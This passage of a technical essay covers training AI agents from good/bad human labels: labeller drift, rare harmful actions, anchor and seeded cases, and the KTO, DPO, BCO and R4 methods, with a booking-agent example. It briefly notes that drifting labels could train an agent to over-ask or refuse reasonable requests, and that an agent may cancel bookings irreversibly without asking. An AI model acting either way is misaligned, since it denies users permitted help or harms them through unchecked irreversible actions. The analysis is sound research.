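| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People thus tended to praise the detour when the dog had been bad and punish it otherwise. The difference between −18.3 and −10.8 was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that people were harsher on the alright dog than on the good one. If they had used the label "good" for positive feedback and "bad" for negative feedback, at least half would have called the step "good" after bad behaviour, and at least half would have called it "bad" after alright or good behaviour.

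The participants knew they were training the dog, so some may have praised the detour as encouragement while still thinking it was a poor route. Somebody who labels finished logs has less reason to encourage an agent, so the effect may be weaker. But a developer who sees only the label can't tell whether "good" meant "worth doing" or "better than last time".

### TAMER and COACH

Two well-known algorithms for learning from live feedback make opposite assumptions about this. TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, assumes a fixed standard. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, explain that it treats feedback H(s, a) as the value of action a in situation s under an ideal policy that the trainer has in mind. The learner fits a prediction Ĥ by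 minimising the squared error

Σ [Ĥ(s, a) − H(s, a)]²

over all the feedback so far, and then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

MacGlashan and colleagues introduced COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which assumes that the standard moves with the agent. It treats feedback as the *advantage* of an action over the agent's current policy π:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

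Here Q^π(s, a) is the average total reward from taking action a and then following the current policy, and V^π(s) is the average from following the current policy all along. V^π therefore serves as the threshold τ. Advantage compares an action with what the agent does now, whereas regret, from the previous section, compares it with the best action available, which doesn't change as the agent learns.

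The booking agent shows why praise for a good action fades as the agent improves. With the earlier rewards, asking the user is worth 0, and cancelling one of two equally likely reservations is worth −4. Suppose the agent asks with probability p and otherwise cancels at random. Then V^π is −4(1 − p), so asking has an advantage of 4(1 − p) and cancelling at random has an advantage of −4p. The table also includes cancelling a reservation the agent is 80% sure about, which is worth −1 and which the agent has hardly ever tried.

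| How often the agent asks | Advantage of asking | Advantage of cancelling when 80% sure | Advantage of cancelling at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| 95% | 0.2 | −0.8 | −3.8 |
| 100% | 0 | −1.0 | −4.0 |

As the agent asks more often, V^π approaches the value of asking, so the advantage of asking shrinks toward zero. A labeller whose threshold was V^π would call asking "good" 97% of the time at first, but only 55% once the agent asked in 95% of cases. The differences between the columns are the same in every row, so comparisons between the actions wouldn't change.

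The third column is a problem for irreversible actions. Cancelling when 80% sure is worse than asking, but a labeller who is used to random cancellations would probably praise it. The agent would then learn from her labels that such cancellations are worth making, and she would start to object only after its behaviour had improved.

The formula fits the praise people gave after bad behaviour, but it doesn't fit all the virtual-dog results. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of 0, yet the mean feedback it received was −18.3. People may have compared the dog with a fixed target as well as with its past behaviour.

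Fading praise does no harm in COACH, which adjusts the policy in proportion to the feedback f times the gradient of log π(a|s). Positive feedback therefore makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero feedback changes nothing. In TAMER, however, weaker praise can lower the predicted value of a good action.

MacGlashan and colleagues designed a demonstration of this on a small wheeled robot. They used many quick rewards to train it to stay still when it saw a ball, and then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. The single reward was so much smaller than the total of the earlier rewards for staying still that it lowered the predicted feedback for staying below that for driving. Because one of the researchers did the training, the demonstration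 shows that this failure can happen, but not how often it would happen with ordinary users.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to neural networks using feedback of +1, 0 or −1, which is very close to good/bad labels. People took 10 to 15 minutes to train agents to complete tasks in the video game Minecraft. The method reuses stored feedback and adjusts for how much more or less likely the current policy is to take the stored action than the earlier policy was. This doesn't update the label itself, so if "good" meant "better than the agent's behaviour at the time", the label may be wrong once the agent has improved.

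This matters more for a developer who collects labels for weeks before training on them. If the developer recorded which version of the agent produced each action, they could at least estimate a separate threshold for each version.

Labellers often give less feedback as an agent improves, but they could be tired rather than satisfied. According to Zhang and colleagues, experimenters have changed what a labeller's silence means by telling labellers how the agent would interpret it. A developer should tell labellers what a missing label will mean, or require a label for every action.

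### When harmful actions become rare

A labeller's standard can also shift with how often she sees bad cases. This drift is likely in any successful project, because harmful actions become rarer as the agent improves.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that people widen a category when its members become rare. In the one of their seven studies closest to good/bad labelling of actions, 84 students approved or rejected 240 proposals for scientific experiments, one at a time. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. For half of the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. These students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, while the other half didn't.

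In simpler studies with blue and purple dots, people called more of the purple dots blue when blue ones became rare. This happened even when Levari and colleagues told them that blue dots would become rare or asked them to be consistent. A $10 bonus for the five most consistent participants seems to have weakened the effect, but didn't remove it. Asking labellers to keep the same standard is therefore unlikely to stop it from shifting.

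Other experiments have found the opposite. People searching for rare things, such as weapons in luggage, tend to miss more of them as they become rarer. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found both effects using the same dots. When the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, people called more dots blue if nobody told them whether they were right, and fewer if they were told after every answer.

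Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often and try to compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and so say "blue" less.

*False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* gives a similar explanation, that people try to make equal numbers of misses and false alarms. Suppose, in a logistic model, that harmful actions are worth −2, harmless ones are worth 2, and a labeller's threshold is 0. She gets 12% of each kind wrong, so her misses and false alarms are equal if the two kinds are equally common. If only 10 of 1,000 actions are harmful, she has to lower her threshold to about −2.9 to equalise them, and then she misses about 7 of the 10. Real shifts are usually smaller.

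### The meta-analysis of rare targets

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 results from 29 publications on visual search. Each result compared people's performance when 40 to 60% of images contained a target with their performance when 1 to 30% did. The results distinguish between *sensitivity*, which is how well people could tell targets from other things, and the *criterion*, which is how much evidence they needed before reporting a target.

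| | Combined result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion, common minus rare targets | −1.80 standard deviations | −2.14 to −1.46 |
| Sensitivity, common minus rare targets | 0.13 standard deviations | −0.11 to 0.37 |
| Extra criterion shift with feedback after every answer | −0.97 | −1.86 to −0.08 |
| Extra criterion shift with feedback after each block of answers | 0.14 | −0.27 to 0.55 |

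People needed much more evidence to report a target when targets were rare, but how well they could see targets did not clearly change. Feedback after every answer made the shift larger. The shift also grew with the difference between the two target rates. The analysis found no significant difference between professionals and novices.

The main result seems solid, but the size of the shift may be overestimated. Smaller studies reported bigger shifts, which often means that small studies with weak results went unpublished. The result for feedback is less certain, because Caruso and colleagues ran 24 tests of factors that might change the effect and found two significant, when about one would be expected by chance. The experiment with dots supports the feedback result more directly, because it varied the feedback and kept everything else the same. The evidence on feedback after each block comes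 from a single publication.

These results don't simply contradict those of Levari and colleagues, because searching an image for a target is a different task from classifying a single item. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked novices and medical professionals to identify a kind of abnormal blood cell. When abnormal cells became rare and participants got feedback, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal, though the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly. The paper also describes earlier studies in which people missed more rare targets even without feedback, because they already knew that targets were rare.

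Nobody in these experiments labelled an agent's actions, so applying the results to agents is a guess. A labeller who reads one short action at a time and never learns whether she was right is much like the students with the research proposals, and will probably start calling more harmless actions "bad". A labeller who looks for one dangerous step in a log of 200 is doing something closer to a visual search, and will probably miss more harmful steps. Misses also become more likely if the labelling tool marks each answer right or wrong, or if the labeller knows that the agent rarely does harm.

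### What each shift does to the labels

Suppose an agent's actions are worth −2 (harmful), 1 (acceptable but borderline) or 4 (clearly fine). At first, 200 of every 1,000 actions are harmful, 200 are borderline and 600 are fine. After training, only 10 are harmful, 200 are borderline and 790 are fine. The labeller's threshold for "good" can then stay at 0, rise to 1 because "bad" now covers a wider range of values, or fall to −1 because "bad" covers a narrower range.

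| Expected number per 1,000 actions | Before training, τ = 0 | After, τ = 0 | After, τ = 1 | After, τ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 200 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All "bad" labels | 241 | 77 | 147 | 36 |
| Harmless actions labelled "bad" | 65 | 68 | 137 | 29 |
| Harmful actions labelled "good" | 24 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.7 |

If the labeller's "bad" category widens, "bad" labels fall by only 39% when harmful actions fall by 95%, so the developer may conclude that training is working poorly. About 14 in 15 of the "bad" labels are now for harmless actions, and an agent trained on them would probably ask for confirmation too often or refuse reasonable requests.

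If the labeller's category of "bad" narrows, the labels make the agent look better than it is. The labeller marks only about 7 of the 10 harmful actions "bad" and the others "good". For actions that can't be undone, this is usually the worse mistake, because an unnecessary question takes a minute of the user's time, while a mistaken deletion can do much more harm. A developer can't detect the problem by counting "bad" labels, since the count would also be low if the agent were behaving well.

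### Anchor cases

The simplest way to measure drift is to have labellers judge some of the same actions, called *anchor cases*, again at regular intervals. If labellers called the anchors "good" 70% of the time in January and 50% in June, and the anchors are all of similar value, the threshold has risen by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The developer can add 0.85 to the values estimated from the June labels.

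Chen and colleagues tested this idea on the LMArena votes. For each model, they used votes on pairs of other unchanged models to estimate how strict voters were each month, then subtracted that estimate. The average rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, so a shared change in voters' standards explained most of the rise. Correcting for a shared change works less well if labellers become stricter about only one thing. For example, anchors about wasted money won't show that labellers have become stricter about permissions.

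Anchors are most useful when they are close to the threshold, because an action that everybody calls "good" will probably keep that label after the threshold moves. With 100 labels of borderline anchors in January and 100 in June, the estimated shift has a standard error of about 0.28, so a shift of 0.85 would be clear but one of 0.3 wouldn't.

Repeating a random sample of cases can easily miss a change in a rare label. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled sentences, with 80 hidden repeats to check for drift. One of them gave the same label both times on 67 of the 80, and only two of the 13 changes involved the label "annoying". Yet in one group of papers, this person's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The items were in random order within each batch,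 so the change affected comparisons between groups of papers less than it affected the rates.

Anchors also can't show why a label changed. If a labeller has become harder to please, correcting her later labels makes sense. But if she has learned something, for example that full access exposes an account to theft, her later label is more accurate and the developer should relabel the old actions. Asking labellers to explain a few changed labels would help the developer tell these cases apart.

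Standardising each labeller's answers slightly improved agreement on translations, but it is a riskier remedy for drift. If a developer adjusts each month's labels so that the same share is "good", an agent that improves from 80% to 95% good actions will appear not to have improved. Standardising on the anchors alone is safer.

### Seeded cases

A developer can also mix in *seeded cases*, actions already known to be harmful, so that labellers keep seeing some. For irreversible actions, these could come from a copy of the environment or from edited logs, so nobody has to be harmed to make them.

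The best evidence that a labeller's standard shifts over time comes from *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022), which collected over 300,000 judgements of skin lesions from 803 people. Each block had 80 images, of which either 20% or 50% showed skin cancer. When people got feedback on every answer, a 50% block made them more willing to say "cancer" in the next block, and a 20% block made them less willing. Blocks without feedback had no reliable effect. The effects were modest, at 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations, but just as large in the second half of the next block as in the first.

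For an agent that rarely takes harmful actions, this suggests giving labellers short practice sessions with many harmful actions, and telling them after each answer whether they were right. Giving this feedback during ordinary work, where nearly every action is harmless, could make them miss more of the harmful ones.

Seeding doesn't always work. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, report that in earlier studies, warnings and bursts of frequent fakes failed to stop people checking photo IDs from missing rare ones. In their own experiments, security professionals missed rare fakes much as untrained people did. Feedback can also overcorrect. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancer.

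Seeded cases are useful even if they don't change the labeller's threshold, because the developer can use them to measure how often she misses harmful actions. If 10 of 1,000 real actions are harmful, the developer can't tell how many of those 10 the labeller called "good". But if the developer adds 90 seeded harmful cases and the labeller misses 24 of them, she probably misses about a quarter of similar real ones. This estimate holds only if the seeded cases are as hard to spot as real ones. The developer should leave the seeded cases out when estimating how often the agent does harm, since they raise the share of harmful actions in the sample from 1% to about 9%.

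### AI judges

An AI judge doesn't get tired, and if it reads each log in a fresh conversation, the logs it read earlier can't affect its standard. But its standard can change suddenly when the developer rewrites its prompt or the provider updates the model. The update may not be obvious, because providers sometimes change a model without changing its name. Chen and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, whose underlying model handled some tasks differently in June 2023 than it had in March.

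Developers can avoid some of this by using a dated version of the judge, saving its exact prompt with every label, and running it on the anchor cases before and after any change. If the standard has changed, they can also have the new judge relabel all the old logs, which would usually be too expensive with people. LMSYS, the organisation that ran Chatbot Arena, similarly used one language model and one set of written criteria to tag the difficulty of every prompt after the fact, so the tags mean the same thing for prompts from 2023 and 2024.

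## Training an agent on single labelled outcomes

Anchor cases and seeded cases help keep labels steady, but a developer still has to use the labels to train the agent's policy. DPO trains a policy directly on comparisons, so it can't use a good/bad label on a single outcome. KTO and several later methods can.

### Why DPO needs two outputs

Both methods start from the *log-ratio*, which measures how much training has changed the probability of an output y in situation x:

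r(x, y) = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π is the policy in training and π_ref is the *reference model*, usually a copy of the policy from before this stage of training. The log-ratio starts at 0. It reaches 2 when the policy is about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to produce y, and falls below 0 when the policy is less likely to produce y.

For a preferred output y_w and a rejected output y_l, the DPO loss is

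−log σ(β·r(x, y_w) − β·r(x, y_l))

where a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. This is the Bradley–Terry model with β·r in place of the value u. For the optimal policy, which trades reward against distance from the original model, the two are related by

β·r(x, y) = u(x, y) − β·log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every output the model could produce in situation x, which is far too many to add up. DPO doesn't need to compute it, because two outputs in the same situation have the same Z(x), which drops out when DPO subtracts one output's reward from the other's. A single output leaves nothing to subtract. Subtracting the reward for Monday's cancellation from the reward for Tuesday's doesn't remove the sums either, because the two situations are different and each has its own Z(x).

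DPO learns from pairs of actions, so a booking agent that has cancelled reservation A provides no DPO example until somebody supplies a second action. Several attempts at one task may still not produce a pair, since they might all succeed or all fail. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training on computer programs, where each DPO pair needs one program that passes its tests and one that fails. KTO could also use programs that had no counterpart.

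DPO can also struggle when the two outputs are nearly identical. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) reports that DPO failed on correct and incorrect tool calls that often differed in a single parameter value. DPO's update depends on the difference between the gradients of the two outputs' log-probabilities, so the parts they share contribute little to it. Calls to cancel two different reservations, for example, may differ only in the reservation number.

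### How KTO uses one label

KTO replaces the second output with a reference point z₀. In theory, z₀ is the average log-ratio of the policy's own outputs, a measure of how far the whole policy has moved from the reference model. The value of an output is then

v = λ_D·σ(β(r − z₀)) if the label is "good"

v = λ_U·σ(β(z₀ − r)) if the label is "bad"

The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable examples count. The loss for one example is its weight minus v, so training raises the log-ratio of desirable outputs above z₀ and lowers that of undesirable outputs below it.

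The reference point, z₀, discourages changes that make good outputs more likely only by moving the policy far from the reference model in general. Such changes would also raise z₀, so the value would hardly improve. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed z₀, accuracy on a set of school maths problems fell by 4 points.

Calculating z₀ exactly would mean generating many new outputs, so KTO uses a biased estimate that takes little compute. It pairs each situation in the current batch with an output from a different situation, averages the log-ratios, and uses 0 if the average is negative.

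In KTO, z₀ measures how far the policy has moved. It shifts during training, much as COACH's baseline does, although Theorem 4.2 assumes it is fixed. Despite its name, z₀ is not the zero point that separates actions worth taking from the rest. KTO gets information about which actions are worth taking only from the labels.

### One update, worked through

Suppose β = 1, z₀ = 0.5 and both weights are 1. A good action with a log-ratio of 2 then has a value of σ(1.5), or 0.82, and one with a log-ratio of 8 has a value of σ(7.5), or 0.9994.

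Let s = σ(β(r − z₀)). The update moves the policy by an amount proportional to

λ·β·s(1 − s)·∇log π(y|x)

making the action more likely after a "good" label and less likely after a "bad" one. The factor s(1 − s) is 0.149 for the first action and 0.0006 for the second. If the gradients are of similar size, the first label moves the policy about 270 times as much. KTO has already made the second action about 3,000 times as likely as it was, so there is little reason to push it further.

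With the usual setting of β = 0.1, the factors would be 0.249 and 0.218, so the two labels would count almost equally. Long trajectories can still reach the flat part of the curve, because a trajectory's log-ratio is a sum over all its tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes). An average change of 0.01 per token over 10,000 tokens adds up to 100.

### Weights when bad labels are rare

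KTO's weights determine how reliable an action has to be before training encourages it. If a share q of an action's labels are "good", the average push on it is proportional to

q·λ_D − (1 − q)·λ_U

This is positive only if q is above λ_U/(λ_D + λ_U). With equal weights, KTO encourages an action that labellers call good more than half the time. In the earlier example, a wrong cancellation lost nine times as much as a right one gained, so the agent needed to be more than 90% sure before cancelling. Setting λ_U to nine times λ_D gives the same 90% threshold if the labels record whether each cancellation turned out to be right.

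Ethayarajh and colleagues instead recommend setting the weights from the number of labels of each kind. With n_D good examples and n_U bad ones, they found that it usually works best to keep

λ_D·n_D / (λ_U·n_U)

between 1 and 1.5, so that good examples have slightly more total weight. They suggest reversing this balance when avoiding harm matters more, as in preventing toxic text.

| Labels per 1,000 actions | Weights under the default rule | Share of "good" labels needed before KTO encourages an action |
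|---|---|---|
| 500 good, 500 bad | λ_U = 1, λ_D from 1 to 1.5 | 40 to 50% |
| 990 good, 10 bad | λ_D = 1, λ_U from 66 to 99 | 98.5 to 99% |

The first row is much too lenient for a non-refundable cancellation, so the developer should reverse the balance. In the second, the default is already stricter than the 90% that the rewards imply. It is also very sensitive to labelling mistakes. If a labeller wrongly marked 2% of harmless actions "bad", KTO would discourage all of them. For irreversible actions, it seems better to base the weights on how bad a mistake would be than on the number of labels.

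### What the 2024 experiments tested

KTO's first results came from models that are now very old. In the main comparison, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated chatbot answers. One version of KTO used both answers from each preference pair, and another used only one answer per prompt.

| Score | Before | DPO | KTO, both answers | KTO, one answer per prompt |
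|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |

KTO with one answer per prompt used half as much data as DPO and beat it by 10 points on GSM8K, but the differences on general knowledge and programming were negligible. In a separate test on another dataset, people chose KTO's answers over the dataset's own 72.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% for DPO's answers.

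In another experiment, KTO still beat DPO after the researchers discarded up to 90% of the good examples and adjusted the weights. Discarding 90% left about ten bad examples for every good one, whereas a competent agent's logs contain far more good examples than bad ones. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) removed each kind in turn and found that good examples helped more. This is mildly reassuring for developers with few bad labels. However, the study measured how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers, and an agent could do well on that measure while still making a rare disastrous mistake.

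Most of the labels in these experiments came from comparisons rather than absolute judgements. Ethayarajh and colleagues took existing preference pairs and labelled the winner good and the loser bad, which they describe as a naive assumption. An excellent answer could therefore be labelled bad and a terrible one good, depending on the answer it was compared with. Using one answer per prompt removes the pairing, but the label still comes from a comparison. The experiments therefore show that KTO can learn from unpaired examples, but not how much a developer gains from labels that reflect a real zero point.

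### When DPO should win

For feedback that is already in pairs, Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better if the preferences contain little noise and few cycles, and KTO to do better if they are noisy or contradictory. KTO gives little weight to examples that conflict strongly with the current policy, which helps if those examples are mistakes but can leave the policy undertrained if they are correct.

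Part of their argument is a theorem about two outputs, the first of which most people prefer. The optimal DPO policy can still favour the second if the reference model is much more likely to produce it. With β = 0.1 and 60% of people preferring the first output, this happens when the reference model is more than about 58 times as likely to produce the second as the first. A KTO update with equal weights makes the first output more likely relative to the second.

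This comparison is slightly unfair because it sets DPO's final policy against the direction of a single KTO step. DPO's first steps also move towards the majority's choice. The theorem shows that DPO can stop before reaching that choice, but it doesn't show that KTO will reach it in practice.

### Binary Classifier Optimization

A simpler way to train on labels is to treat the log-ratio as the score of an ordinary classifier that predicts "good" or "bad". Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, prove that this is closely related to DPO. Write a for β times the log-ratio of a good output and b for β times that of a bad one. Then

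−log σ(a − b) < −log σ(a) − log σ(−b)

The left side is the DPO loss. The right side is the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, for one good and one bad example. The inequality holds because (1 + e^(−a))(1 + e^b) expands to 1 + e^(b−a), whose logarithm is the DPO loss, plus two positive terms. Reducing the classification loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, and each term of the classification loss can be computed from a single output.

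The upper bound can be very loose. If a = 8 and b = 4, the DPO loss is 0.02 but the classification loss is 4.02, because the classifier treats any output scoring above 0 as good. Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) tightens the bound by subtracting δ, the midpoint between the average scores of good and bad outputs, from each score. Here δ is 6, and the classification loss falls to 0.25.

According to *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), BCO averages good and bad scores together in each batch, so the midpoint δ shifts towards the scores of the more common label. If good actions average 4, bad ones average −4, and 99% are good, the joint average is 3.92, while the midpoint between the two averages is 0. Ma and colleagues keep a separate running average for each label.

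The proof also assumes that good and bad labels come from the same mix of situations. Real labels usually don't. If a chatbot is good at writing and poor at coding, most of its "good" labels will be on writing requests and most of its "bad" ones on coding. BCO corrects for this by training a small classifier to predict the label from the request alone. It then multiplies the loss on each bad example by

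P(good | x) / P(bad | x)

On a simulated set of user ratings, the plain classifier beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers 12.2% of the time, and adding both corrections raised this to 16.2%. KTO did not improve the smaller of the two models on two of three such datasets. On one set of ordinary preference pairs, KTO achieved only about half of DPO's improvement, so its advantage over DPO in the original experiments was not universal.

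BCO's correction for different situations could be harmful for an agent. Suppose half of the labelled runs are routine, with 10% "bad" labels, and the other half are ambiguous cancellations, where two reservations match the request, with 90% "bad" labels. A bad label gets a weight of 9 in a routine run but only 0.11 in an ambiguous cancellation. This gives good and bad labels equal total weight within each kind of situation, so BCO learns only whether an action is better than average for that situation. It would treat a way of cancelling that is right 20% of the time as probably good, because the average for ambiguous cancellations is 10%.

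The correction makes labels more like comparisons, which removes much of their absolute information. If the logs include many runs in which the agent asked the user, training will still favor asking. If they include none, BCO will encourage the 20% option, whereas KTO with equal weights would discourage it.

### Search agents trained on whole trajectories

The most relevant recent comparison of KTO and DPO is *Bathys* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which trained two models to search the web for hard-to-find answers. Both models first learned to imitate successful searches, then continued training, each with either KTO or DPO. For KTO, whole trajectories were labelled good if they were complete and supported by evidence, and bad if they had problems such as wrong answers, timeouts, invalid tool calls or needless extra searching.

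| Accuracy on 200 questions | Before | After DPO | After KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-billion-parameter model | 53.5% | 49.5% | 57.0% |
| 27-billion-parameter model | 65.0% | 63.5% | 66.5% |

Both models scored higher after KTO and lower after DPO than they did at the start. For the smaller model, the 7.5-point gap between the KTO and DPO versions is only 15 questions. If the two scores were independent, that gap would be about 1.5 standard errors, too small to rule out chance. The uncertainty may be smaller because both versions answered the same questions. For the larger model, KTO's improvement over the starting point is three questions, and Chen and colleagues say that these results don't establish statistical significance.

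The data were only partly unpaired. Some trajectories came from the agents' own earlier runs, and others from a collection that paired a stronger model's searches with failed ones. KTO didn't use the pairing, but it benefited from good and bad examples selected for contrast, which a developer working from ordinary logs wouldn't have. The DPO version used pairs built from the same pool. As the paper notes, the experiment therefore compares two complete recipes and can't isolate the effect of the loss.

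However, timeouts became more common after KTO, rising from 9.5% to 20% for the smaller model and from 15.5% to 26% for the larger one, even though they were labelled "bad". The label covered many kinds of failure, and the models apparently improved on some while getting worse on this one. A later stage of reinforcement learning, in which the agents made new attempts, cut timeouts to 0.5% and 4.5%. New attempts are harmless when an agent only reads web pages, but an agent that cancels real bookings can't practise this way.

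### Good/bad labels for simulated robots

KTO and BCO change the policy directly. Researchers who train robots more often use labels to learn a reward model first. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show people one short clip at a time and ask for a rating on a scale that can have as few as two steps. The reward model predicts a total reward R for the clip, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The probability of rating class i is proportional to

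exp(−k(R − B_i)(R − B_{i+1}))

where B_i and B_{i+1} are the lower and upper boundaries of the class and k is larger when labels are less noisy. Training minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the actual ratings.

With only two labels, "bad" and "good", there is one boundary, B, and the formula simplifies to P(good) = σ(k(R − B)). This is the earlier logistic model of a label, with B as the threshold. The method sets B so that the share of clips with R above B matches the share that people labelled good.

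Their user study is one of the few to compare good/bad labels directly with pairwise comparisons. Twenty people spent 30 minutes on each format, in random order, to train a simulated robot. They gave 14.0 labels a minute but 8.7 comparisons. Each comparison involves two clips, so they judged more clips a minute when comparing (17.4). Robots trained on labels did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. The participants found comparing more demanding and more discouraging, though they liked the two formats equally.

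The performance results are uncertain because each robot task had only six or seven people. The clips also lasted only one or two seconds, so the labellers never had to give a single label to a long trajectory.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, object that this loss pushes all clips in the same class towards the same predicted reward, even if some are much better than others. With three or more classes, it pulls clips in the middle classes towards the centre of their class's range. With two, the loss is lowest when every good clip scores 1 and every bad clip scores 0, so it still ignores differences within each class.

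Their method, R4, uses only the order of the classes. It draws one trajectory from each class and ranks them by predicted reward. The loss is the mean squared difference between these ranks and the human ratings. If people rated three trajectories 1, 2 and 0 but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. R4 smooths the ranking so that small changes in predicted reward change the loss. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if people rate without error, R4 accepts every reward function that puts the classes in the right order and rejects all others.

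In simulations with ratings calculated from the true reward, R4 learned faster or performed better at the end of training than the older method on all three robot tasks that used a fixed set of rated trajectories. On six other tasks, the ratings arrived while the robot was learning, and R4 matched or beat the older method and three methods that learn from comparisons. It learned significantly faster than all four methods on three of these tasks and reached significantly better final performance on four. R4 also beat the older method in a study of eight people who each gave 100 ratings per task. They chose their own scales, of 4 to 12 steps, and some used certain ratings only once. They reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 out of 7. Nobody in this study compared pairs, so it can't show that rating is easier than comparing.

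With good/bad labels, R4 draws one good and one bad trajectory and requires only that the good one score higher. This turns the labels into comparisons and loses the zero point, which a developer can recover by finding the score that best separates the labelled good trajectories from the bad ones. If a labeller's standard has changed, R4 will also compare trajectories that she judged by different standards.

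### One label for a long trajectory

*Credit assignment* means deciding which of an agent's actions deserve credit or blame for a result. The log-probability of a trajectory is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps, so KTO raises or lowers every step's log-probability with equal weight. If the booking agent takes 40 steps and only the last is a mistake, a "bad" label also discourages the 39 good ones.

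Many labels can partly correct this, because the good steps also appear in successful runs. Suppose the agent searches for reservations in all of 1,000 runs. In 100 of them, it finds two matches and cancels one without asking, and half of those runs turn out badly. Of the other 900 runs, 5% turn out badly for unrelated reasons. The table shows each step's net push when λ_D = 1 and labels differ only in their weight.

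| Step | In good runs | In bad runs | Net push, λ_U = 1 | λ_U = 9 | λ_U = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | 905 | 95 | +810 | +50 | −995 |
| Cancelling without asking | 50 | 50 | 0 | −400 | −950 |

With equal weights, KTO doesn't discourage the reckless cancellation. With λ_U = 9 it does, while still slightly encouraging the search. With λ_U = 20, it discourages the search too. The effect on the search changes sign at λ_U = 9.5, where good and bad runs have equal total weight. When labels cover whole trajectories, reversing the default balance to avoid harm therefore also penalises steps that every run contains.

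Ma and colleagues describe a similar problem in personalising chatbots. They treated one user's writing as good examples and other people's as bad, which also penalised everything the writers had in common. To correct this, they estimate how much of the "bad" data is shared behaviour and subtract that part from the penalty. A developer could try the same with the steps that failed runs share with successful ones.

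*CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulates a case where the harm is spread over many steps. Language-model agents tried to reach destinations in a simplified New York while other agents tried to talk them into passing billboards. The researchers had no reliable pairs and no reward for each step, so they trained the agents with KTO on whole trajectories labelled desirable or undesirable. Over ten rounds, the share of agents that reached their destination rose unsteadily from 46.0% to 57.3%. Even in the safest round, 70.7% still ended up at a billboard at some point.

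Yet the agents turned down more than 90% of individual suggestions to go to a billboard. Most of the remaining failures were delayed or indirect, so it was hard to tell which step had caused them. Three AI judges who read the trajectories agreed fairly well on whether an agent was heading for its goal (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65), but much less on whether it had resisted manipulation (0.20). Asking for a label on every step won't help much if labellers can't identify the harmful step.

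Software can sometimes supply the finer labels. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* labels the functions within a program instead of giving the whole program one pass or fail. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) points out that training only on outcomes gives two successful runs the same reward even if one contained many failed tool calls. It adds a reward based on how a run's share of valid calls compares with that of other attempts at the same task. Neither approach would catch the booking agent's worst mistake, because cancelling the wrong reservation is a valid tool call.

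A developer often knows in advance which tool calls are irreversible. A labeller can therefore judge such a call, for example a cancellation, separately from the other steps, given everything the agent had seen up to that point, and the developer can apply the label only to that call's tokens. The label would then neither encourage nor discourage earlier steps, such as searches. This misses earlier mistakes, such as a careless search, so the labeller would need a way to mark those too.

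### Actions that nobody labelled

Logs contain labels only for actions that the old policy took. If the booking agent never asked the user, no label can show that asking would have been good. Training on a "bad" label makes the cancellation less likely, but doesn't determine which action the agent takes instead.

Suppose the agent cancels A 40% of the time, cancels B 40% of the time and asks 20% of the time. If "bad" labels on cancelling A reduce it to 10% and the other two options grow in proportion, asking rises from 20% to 30% and cancelling B rises from 40% to 60%. The agent will keep cancelling B without asking until enough of those cancellations have been labelled "bad" too, and each one may make a user miss a trip.

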